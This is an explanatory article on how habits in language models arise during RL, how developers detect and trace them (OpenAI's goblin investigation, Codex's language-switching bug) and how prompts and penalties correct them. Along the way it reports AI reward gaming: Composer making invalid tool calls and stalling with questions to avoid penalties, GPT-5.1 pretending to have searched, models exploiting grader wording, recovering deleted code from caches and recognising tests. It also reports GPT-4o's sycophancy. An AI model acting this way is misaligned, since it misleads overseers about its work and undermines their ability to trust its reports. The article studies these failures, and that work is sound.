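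The simplified model greatly overstates how quickly rare strategies spread, though. In the equation with the factor $p(1-p)$, matched as in the table, a strategy that starts at 0.1% would need around 25,000 steps to reach half of the rollouts. *Physics of RL* uses a different toy model to examine the trade-off between a strategy's starting probability and the diversity of training. In that model, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking takes over is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so making up for each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying diversity by a roughly constant factor.

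In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the effect in four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints more often did what the grader rewarded, as the researchers had expected.

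vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's RL run was too short or too narrow, or perhaps something particular to o3's training mattered. For now, it would be premature to attribute an odd habit in a coding agent to reward-seeking when simple transfer would explain it.

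### Gaps in the scoring

A habit can also spread because the scoring gives it a direct advantage that the developers overlooked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two such cases at Cursor. The company had begun training its Composer model on live use as well as simulated tasks. It serves a version to customers, turns their responses into rewards, and can release an updated version within hours.

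When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Discarding an example can change what the model learns. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that the agent succeeds in a quarter of its valid attempts at a hard type of task. Those attempts average −0.5, so training makes them less likely overall. Some of the probability they lose can shift to broken tool calls, which training never makes less likely because those examples are discarded. Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples.

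In the other, subtler case, part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made to a user's code. Jackson and colleagues explain that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask some questions when a request was ambiguous, but the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though its account doesn't specify the change.

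The decline in edits would have continued without a fix, which is a little puzzling. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1, and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is worth −0.2 on average, so the agent does better to ask a question. An edit with a 90% chance is worth +0.8, so the agent does better to make it. The agent should therefore stop adding questions once it has put off all the risky edits. Cursor attributes the continued incentive to "a particular quirk in our reward function", which it doesn't describe, but the effect was that excessive questions were never penalized enough to stop the decline.

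Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes exploits more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users object when an agent stops doing its job. The clarifying questions only partly support this argument. Any objections from users evidently didn't lower the reward enough to correct the habit, and Cursor had to find it by watching the editing rate.

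Gaps in a reward can also encourage a way of phrasing things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an early reward for factual questions that ranked confident correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, abstentions, hedged wrong answers and confident wrong answers. The grader inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, and had the grader score hedged answers as abstentions, whether they were right or wrong. Reflection suggests that this can help keep the model from becoming too reluctant to answer in other kinds of task.

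Beam's teacher model and Composer both learned to ask too many questions, but for different reasons. The teacher model carried a useful behaviour into conversations that didn't need it, so a penalty on needless questions addressed the problem fairly directly. Composer's questions avoided the risk of a bad edit. If Cursor had penalized only the questions, Composer might have learned to delay the work in another way, such as proposing a plan and waiting for approval. Needless questions look much the same in either case, so a developer would have to examine the rewards to know which correction to make.

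## How do developers notice such a habit and find its cause?

Developers often learn of a habit when a user complains or an employee notices an odd answer, and only afterward count how often it happens. Finding the cause takes longer, because the same output could come from the reward, the imitation data, the system prompt or a fault in the software.

### Why ordinary evaluations miss habits

An evaluation checks for what its designers had in mind, so it can miss unexpected changes between two versions of a model, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out. A coding benchmark counts passing tests, so an agent that starts calling every bug a gremlin gets the same score as before. Cursor writes in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well, although style matters to users.

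Even a test that looks for the right habit can miss it by chance. If the habit appears in a fraction $p$ of outputs, the chance that a test with $n$ prompts contains no example is:

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

A test of 500 prompts has about a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of missing a habit that appears in 1 of 1,000 outputs. In a million uses, the same habit would appear about 1,000 times. A developer would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

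Developers can rarely recognise a habit from a single instance. Suppose an old model mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 answers and a new one in 2.75. In a test of 500 prompts, the new model would have about a 25% chance of never mentioning goblins, and the old model would have a 39% chance of mentioning them at least once. Developers using samples this small could easily miss that the rate had nearly tripled.

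In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) worked out what a stricter standard would require. They assumed that an audit would reliably spot a new misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 responses, the rarest behaviour they could expect to catch occurred in roughly 0.003% of responses, or about 20 times on average.

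A larger test won't help much if its prompts are unlike real use. Many evaluations use difficult or adversarial prompts, while a verbal habit may depend on ordinary, relaxed conversation. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blogger's search of their own chat history, suggests that a casual tone leads ChatGPT to mention these creatures. The blogger never saw Codex mention them and suspects that always addressing it in an authoritative voice is the reason.

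Tests can also be easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation and 5.4% of those from real conversations. This matters most for misconduct that a model might avoid when it detects signs of a test. For a harmless figure of speech, the tests' exam-like wording is probably a bigger problem than the model recognising them.

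### How habits come to light

Users see far more output than any test team, so their complaints can reveal habits that evaluations miss. In March 2026, the Hacker News user pants2 complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that ChatGPT had used the word "goblin" three times in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Others in the discussion had noticed the same habit, but their explanations ranged from a deliberate watermark to the usefulness of "gremlin" as shorthand for hidden complexity. They couldn't tell from the chats alone which explanation, if any, was right.

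Complaints are also noisy. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem on the August 2025 faults that the first reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the output people were complaining about.

Staff impressions can give an earlier warning, if the company acts on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, then began withdrawing it within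 days.

Once someone has named a habit, it can be easy to count. A program can search millions of answers for "goblin" and compare how often the word appears from one release to the next. It can't count instruction leaks this way because they share no fixed vocabulary. For example, "Designed for clients over 70" is a leak on the accountants' page but could be proper advertising on a travel agent's.

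Developers can find habits before any customer sees them by reading rollouts during training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then trained the model to rebuild it, with the original tests as the reward. Once, the model found a leftover Python type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Such solutions can pass the tests, so developers couldn't detect them from the score alone. Cursor found them with "agentic monitoring tools", but doesn't explain how these work or how much they miss.

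### Searching for habits before release

Developers can also look for changes without deciding in advance which ones matter. In *model diffing*, they give two models the same prompts and compare the answers for systematic differences. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model described the differences within each pair of answers, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". Another model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

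This method revealed undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method requires only ordinary access to the models, so outsiders can use it too.

It failed on a subtler case, a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The model's answers to the WildChat prompts almost never showed that assumption, so there was little to detect. Comparing versions would also miss any habit that both versions have to the same degree, such as an instruction leak that has persisted through several releases.

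A more directed search starts from a description of a fault. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool called SURF that generates prompts with various combinations of features, scores the model's answers against the description, and then favours the features that produced the worst answers. A search for unnecessary code found that GPT-5.1 could answer a list of everyday suggestions, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, with a Python program, apparently because the word "if" was repeated. SURF is good at finding the conditions in which a fault appears, but its results don't show how often the fault occurs in normal use, because it seeks out the worst prompts.

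Williams and colleagues estimated that rate by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit detected *calculator hacking*, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI could therefore have caught this before release, although it is only one example, and a fairly common kind of misbehaviour.

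The forecasts were less reliable when the simulated environment differed from the real one. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the two environments rather than from changes in what users asked.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files and tools outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time, among other aids, another model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Developers could use a similar method to replay real website briefs and check the results for leaks.

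### OpenAI's goblin investigation

In April 2026, OpenAI described the best-documented search for the cause of a verbal habit. The search began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%.

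These counts showed that the words had become more frequent around the time of the release, but not why. The percentages also don't show how common the words were to begin with. OpenAI didn't find the level especially alarming and didn't investigate further until the next surge.

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may well predate GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist found "gremlin" in a chat with GPT-4o from November 2024 and "goblin" in one from March 2025. One person's chats can't establish a trend, but they fit the idea that later training strengthened an existing tendency to use these words.

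#### From the Nerdy personality to a reward

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026. This time, OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. Users who had selected the optional Nerdy personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without that setting:

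$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The words were concentrated in the Nerdy setting, whereas OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the model had picked up an internet fashion. This suggested that something about the setting was responsible, but not necessarily its training. The setting's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which could by itself encourage it to mention goblins. People who chose a nerdy assistant may also have asked about different things.

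OpenAI then used Codex to compare training outputs with and without the creature words. This comparison singled out the Nerdy reward, which favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing outputs on the same task rules out the possibility that outputs with "goblin" scored higher only because tasks that tend to elicit the word also tend to earn high scores. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores, because those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in finished answers and scoring them again, but it doesn't report such a test.

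Explaining the rise may not require knowing which of these the grader rewarded, since a word that often appears in successful jokes can spread with them. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because if the reward favoured a broader style, a model that could no longer mention goblins might use another whimsical image instead.

The 76.2% figure also leaves out the size of the advantage. In the growth equations, a habit spreads according to how much better its rollouts score on the total reward. OpenAI's figure covers only one part of the reward and is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, so it would be the same whether the advantage was tiny or large.

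#### Spread to other prompts and later models

A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. During training, mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, as they would if the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. But both rates came from the same training run, and anything else in that run that encouraged whimsical language could have raised both. OpenAI is suitably careful, writing that the evidence, taken together, "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

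OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The reward makes a playful style more common, and some of the playful outputs contain creature words. If developers then use those outputs for SFT, the next model learns to use the words more often. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were legitimate.

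The search showed that the data could have taught the habit, but not how much the data contributed. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence of some lasting change. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the prompt couldn't have been the main cause by then.

#### The fixes and what they can establish

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. This confirmed that the personality was responsible for many of the mentions users saw. However, retiring it also removed its system prompt, so the drop can't be used to measure how much the earlier reward had changed the model.

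OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late to prevent the habit in GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the model's references to goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex's prompt. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the public discovered this instruction in the published code a few days before OpenAI explained it.

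OpenAI's explanation is probably right. The reward favoured the words, their frequency rose during training, and they were most common in the setting that the reward was meant to shape. Still, each of these findings is a correlation. The direct test would be to train two copies of the same starting model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Even if a later model never mentioned goblins, that wouldn't show which change had worked, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together.

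Murray and colleagues did take this further step for some other habits. They studied Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public. Their second tool, TURF, starts from a faulty answer and searches for the feature of the prompt that triggered it, along with matching patterns in the SFT data. They then tested whether the suspected data caused the fault by changing or removing it and training again, a method called data ablation. They also found that many patterns learned in SFT survived the later RL stage, which makes it more plausible that goblins in SFT data could have lasting effects.

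#### Misleading results from a small test

Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, an outsider tried to reproduce the goblin habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of five GPT models with ten samples per prompt. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tester took these results as evidence against a cause in training and leaned towards a weak effect of coding personas.

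Ten samples were far too few, because a habit present in 1% of answers would be absent from all ten about 90% of the time. The prompts were also a poor match for the habit. The model used goblins as metaphors when explaining something else, and naming an animal doesn't call for a metaphor.

Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, had much better evidence. According to the same post, Arena plotted creature words in its own traffic and found the increase there too, though its prompts contained no instruction against goblins. The post also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who guessed that some raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasised their feedback. Alexander was right to suspect the reward, but OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy signal and doesn't mention a group of raters who liked goblins.

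### The language-switching bug in Codex

Another investigation at OpenAI had found a very different cause. After the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, a growing number of users reported that Codex was performing worse. Some complained that it switched languages in the middle of an answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account of the investigation, includes an example in which an English explanation of some code ends in Korean.

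The team had seen no clear problem in its own use or in its main product statistics. It moved all OpenAI employees onto the same setup as customers and linked feedback reports to the exact hardware that had produced each answer. Engineers tested different kinds of hardware, past versions of the Codex program and two months of prompt changes. They also compared the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions and found two extra newlines around the description of the tools, which made no difference.

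The language switching came from a bug in *constrained sampling*, where the software that picks each token excludes any that would break a required format. In Codex, the bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes continued in another language. Tibo estimates the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team expected to release a fix within days, without retraining the model.

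A random sample of 500 sessions would have had up to a 71% chance of including an affected one. But if a developer tests the model without the faulty sampling code, no number of sessions will reveal the bug.

The same investigation found what looks like a trained habit. When Codex repeatedly failed to edit a file with its patching tool, it sometimes deleted the file and recreated it. This usually gives the right result but is risky if something interrupts the agent after the deletion. The team planned to improve future models and, in the meantime, limit dangerous sequences of edits.

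### Telling a trained habit from a software fault

The most useful comparisons are between models, dates and platforms, as the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers in August 2025 illustrate. Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 all began to show the problem on 25 August, the day Anthropic changed the software on one type of server. The same models ran normally on other companies' platforms, and undoing the change ended the problem. Training would be a very hard way to explain this pattern, since three existing models don't acquire the same habit overnight.

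| Check | Likely result for a trained habit | Likely result for a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model on different servers or in another harness | The habit continues | The problem disappears where the faulty part is absent |
| Compare the starting date with release records | It matches a new model | It matches a software or hardware change |
| Test other models on the same system | Models with different training differ | Several models may show the problem |
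| Undo the software change | The habit continues | The problem stops |
| Inspect the tokens sent to the model and how the software picks the next one | Nothing is wrong | There may be damaged input or a faulty choice |
| Test earlier versions saved during training, on sound software | The habit becomes more common as training proceeds | None of them shows the problem |

Developers need to combine these checks, because any one of them can mislead. A company may release a new model and a new harness on the same day, so developers can't tell from the date alone which one caused a habit. A habit can also respond to a change in settings even if a bug didn't cause it. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once the Nerdy prompt was gone, although training had probably strengthened its tendency to mention them.

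Outsiders can run some of the checks. They can send the same request to a model many times through two harnesses or two cloud providers and compare how often the habit appears. If it appears in every setup, training becomes the more likely explanation. But outsiders can't inspect the token choices or test earlier training checkpoints, and a harness that a company hosts may add instructions they can't see.

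## Why do habits survive release, and what can a system prompt do about them?

A released model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed until the developer ships another version. Finding the cause of a trained habit therefore doesn't remove it from the model customers are using. If a user asks an agent to stop explaining every button, the request works only while it remains in the model's context, and other customers still get the explanations.

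### Reasons for persistence

Developers often start training the next model before they understand the faults of the current one. OpenAI, for example, started training GPT-5.5 before it understood the goblin habit. The developer can then restart an expensive run, try to correct the habit late in training, or release the model with a workaround. OpenAI chose a workaround and put an instruction against goblins in Codex's prompt.

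A habit can also persist after developers remove the reward that produced it, because they may train the next model on outputs they had already collected, which still contain the habit. OpenAI warns that this can happen through preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better) as well as SFT.

Developers tend to wait longest before fixing harmless habits. OpenAI did not address the goblins for months after first counting them, whereas developers would presumably act sooner on an agent that deletes files.

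Other habits have a benefit that the developer wants to keep. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it knew the model was wordier than its predecessor, but thought the wordiness made the model smarter on hard problems. Training the habit away might have reduced that ability.

### Cursor's five-hour release cycle

Cursor greatly shortened the wait between versions of Composer by training it on live use. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

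The speed also helps training because it lets each update use data from the version being changed, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from an older version would make Composer more likely to overdo a behaviour that had stopped helping.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful if they hold up, but Cursor gives no baselines or sample sizes and doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

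A fast cycle corrects a habit only if the habit lowers the reward. Suppose the accounting firm used Composer to build its receipt page, and the page contains the leaked line "Designed for clients over 70". An employee checks that the buttons work, keeps the code and doesn't complain, so both signals are positive. The clients who read the line aren't Cursor's users, so their reactions never reach the training data. Every new version could then make such leaks slightly more common.

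Even when users notice a habit, the signal may be weak. Suppose they send a dissatisfied follow-up after 10% of ordinary responses and 10.5% of responses with an odd metaphor. To detect this difference at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, Cursor would need about 30,000 responses containing the metaphor. If the metaphor appears in 1 of every 1,000 responses, Cursor would have to collect about 30 million responses. Training doesn't require a significance test, but with much less data, chance would mostly determine whether the metaphor became more or less common.

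Fast training can also spread a new habit quickly, as when Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Cursor was already monitoring the editing rate, but it probably wouldn't monitor a habit that nobody had named.

As agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often but to judge a complete result rather than a single edit. A client who reads a finished website might be more likely to notice a leaked instruction. But when a user gives one verdict on hours of work, it is hard to tell which sentence caused it.

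Cursor's product has since been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor's *Composer* page still offers Composer 2.5 and links to the account of real-time training, but it doesn't give a current release interval.

### Corrective lines in the system prompt

Most developers can't update a model every few hours, so they usually try the system prompt first. Unlike retraining, adding a corrective line there changes the model's context without changing its weights. The line can take effect in the next conversation, and the developer can remove it just as quickly.

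Changing the system prompt can alter an agent's behaviour a lot. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026) describes running Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness on a set of programming problems, once with its usual prompt and once with the prompt from Codex. With the Codex prompt, the model studied the code and documentation thoroughly before making a change, whereas with its usual prompt it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. It solved all the problems in the sample with both prompts.

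The best-documented corrective line in a system prompt is one Anthropic wrote to make Claude Code less wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task required more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no regressions, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026.

Users were already complaining about Claude Code for other reasons, and Anthropic investigated by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

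Anthropic doesn't explain how the line caused the damage. The model may have used the text between tool calls to work through problems, in which case the word limit cut useful reasoning along with the padding. The line also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic wrote it to prepare for Opus 4.7. Anthropic now limits model-specific changes to the intended models and runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change.

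#### Why the lines accumulate

Adding a line to a system prompt takes minutes, but removing it safely requires knowing why it is there. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, a blog post from the software firm nilenso, compares these lines to small hacks that pile up in an old codebase. If nobody records the reason for a line, later developers have to guess what it prevents. Breunig found that Claude Code's prompt grew and shrank as new models arrived, but became longer overall.

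Developers sometimes remove these lines from the prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some "hot-fix" instructions were gone, and the post infers that Anthropic had built the corrections into the model.

Anthropic made a much larger cut for later models. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, based on captured prompts, found that the smaller models Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full set of rules, including one against writing comments.

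The larger models may no longer need such rules, but Anthropic's result doesn't show that their old habits are gone, because needless comments may not affect a coding score. Anthropic's staff had another reason to shorten the prompt. Tariq Shihipar, a staff member, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples tend to constrain the newer models.

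### What the prompts suggest about habits

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares prompts to warning signs, which suggest that someone once did something very stupid. By this reasoning, a prompt can be read as a list of a model's past mistakes. The table applies this idea to several coding agents. The habits it suggests are conjectures, mostly from nilenso, and the developers haven't confirmed them.

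| Instruction in the prompt | Agent | Habit it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Call code changes "edits", not "patches" | Cursor | Repeating the name of an internal tool, apply_patch, to the user |
| Write the tool's name as apply_patch, not applypatch | Codex | Using an old tool name learned during RL |
| Never talk to the user through code comments | Gemini CLI | Treating source files as a second chat window |
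| Don't tell users to save or copy a file | Codex | Writing as if the user were in ChatGPT and had to copy the code out |
| Write detailed code even when the user wants short messages | Cursor | Applying a request for brevity to the code as well |
| Avoid purple-on-white designs | Codex | Giving unrelated websites the same colours |

The "patches" example resembles an instruction leak, since the model may be repeating a word from its tool instructions to a user who never saw them. But Cursor might just prefer the word "edits". Breunig notes that developers use system prompts to shape the product as well as to correct the model. Codex's prompt had a rule against adding tests to codebases without any, while Gemini CLI's called for tests with new features and bug fixes. These rules may reflect the developers' different opinions about good engineering rather than opposite habits in the models.

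The case is stronger when several developers independently add similar lines. Breunig found instructions to limit code comments in the prompts for Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and suggests that the models learned to chat in comments from the many public codebases that contain such exchanges. That is plausible, but it is an inference about the training data. Breunig also saw Opus 4.5 reason in code comments when its separate thinking mode was off. So the Gemini rule might have targeted notes the model wrote for itself, which its developers mistook for messages to the user.

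The quality of the sources also varies. OpenAI publishes a recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, which includes the lines about purple designs and saving files. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*), but outsiders have had to capture Claude Code's prompt from running sessions. Breunig cautions that captured copies aren't definitive, because a harness may assemble a different prompt for each task.

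### An experiment with outdated instructions

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how much a single sentence can change an agent's choices. Many software projects contain an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the agent at the start of every session. These files can go out of date. For example, a team might switch from Python's print function to a logging system but leave the line "Use print() for progress messages" in the file.

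Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with conflicts of this kind. They had Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the documented convention and the one in the code. Each agent attempted each project twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

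| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code's choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex's choices that followed the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Neither agent rewrote existing code when given the sentence.

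Xu and Wu attribute this to the *instruction hierarchy*, the order of priority that models learn for different kinds of input. The harness presents the project file as an instruction, but the code reaches the model only as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page or file can't take control of an agent. The added sentence was an instruction that gave the code priority, and the agents followed it.

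The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Xu and Wu didn't test whether the same sentence has less effect in a tool's output, as it should if they are right. The sentence also combined a rule about priority with a request to report inconsistencies, and that request may have led Codex to compare the file and the code more carefully. Claude Code already noticed the conflicts, so the rule about priority probably mattered more for it.

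The experiment is good evidence that a short, relevant instruction can change an agent's choices, but much weaker evidence that it can suppress a trained habit. Xu and Wu tested each convention in both directions, with print in the file and logging in the code for some projects and the reverse in others. This kept a model's own preference from favouring either outcome overall, but a study of trained habits would need to measure that preference. Their sentence was also helped by a trained tendency to follow instructions, whereas a rule against needless comments has to overcome a tendency to write them.

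*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an instruction against a model's preference. In one condition, a written standard required a worse way of coding while the existing code showed a better one. According to *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), agents never chose the better form under this standard, but chose it 33% of the time without a standard. The instruction overrode the agents' preference, but the 33% suggests that the preference was not very strong.

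Xu and Wu's sentence isn't a safe rule for every project either. In all 40 of their projects, the code was current and the file was out of date. If a team has just adopted a new convention but hasn't updated its old code, an agent following the sentence would keep using the old convention.

### Limits of a corrective line

A corrective line in the system prompt leaves the trained tendency in the model's weights. OpenAI has published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from GPT-5.5's instructions and then launches Codex with the remaining instructions. The company offers the command to anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free", so it evidently expects the habit to return. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model mentions goblins with and without those lines.

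People who use the same model through other software may not get the correction. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* explains that when developers build an agent with the company's toolkit and don't set a system prompt, the toolkit supplies a minimal prompt about using tools and omits the rest of Claude Code's instructions. If one of the omitted instructions was suppressing a habit, every developer who uses the minimal prompt may have to rediscover the problem.

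Models also differ in how well they follow the same instruction. Gillen's *From prompt rules to failing tests* describes a few hundred coding sessions with five models from two companies. Current models followed written rules well, although Gillen had expected to show that such rules don't work. However, an instruction file that worked on a current model failed almost every time on the previous generation. Sessions that broke the rules still passed every functional test, so a developer could easily assume that an instruction was working when it wasn't. According to nilenso, Claude Code's instruction to avoid phrases such as "You're absolutely right" didn't stop the excessive praise.

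Every line in a system prompt also takes up context in every request, although the direct cost is small. A 40-word line is roughly 50 tokens, so a million requests would use 50 million tokens and cost $25 at Composer 2.5's standard price of $0.50 per million input tokens. More importantly, a line may interfere with other work, as Anthropic's word limit did, or remove useful text, as OpenAI's broad ban on self-describing interfaces could.

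Outdated instructions can waste effort without causing visible failures. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real instructions that had gone out of date, using 22 bug-fixing tasks and 732 runs. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents tried the old location in 78 of 80 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run, a third more than with a corrected command. The study detected no extra effort for the other two instructions. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so success rates did not reflect the wasted work. None of the agents repaired the instruction file.

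## How is a targeted penalty built?

A targeted penalty changes the model's weights, so it can reduce a habit wherever customers use the model and doesn't take up a line of the system prompt. In the simplest version, the deduction is a fixed amount:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda d$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the detector finds the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use this formula with many penalties at once. They train chat models for counselling and story-writing, and deduct 0.5 for each listed fault that a judge finds in a reply.

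Ordinary grading criteria rarely penalize faults. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalize faults such as false statements or forbidden content. A grader with a typical rubric could confirm that a page has everything in the brief without checking for anything that shouldn't be there.

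The steps below use instruction leaks as the example. The leak detector is an illustration, not a known company's method.

### Defining the habit

The definition of the habit should be clear enough that two people reading the same page would mark the same lines. For example, a line counts as a leak if it repeats or responds to the client's instructions, visitors don't need it, and the client didn't ask for it to appear. Defining a leak as "text that sounds like a prompt" is too vague.

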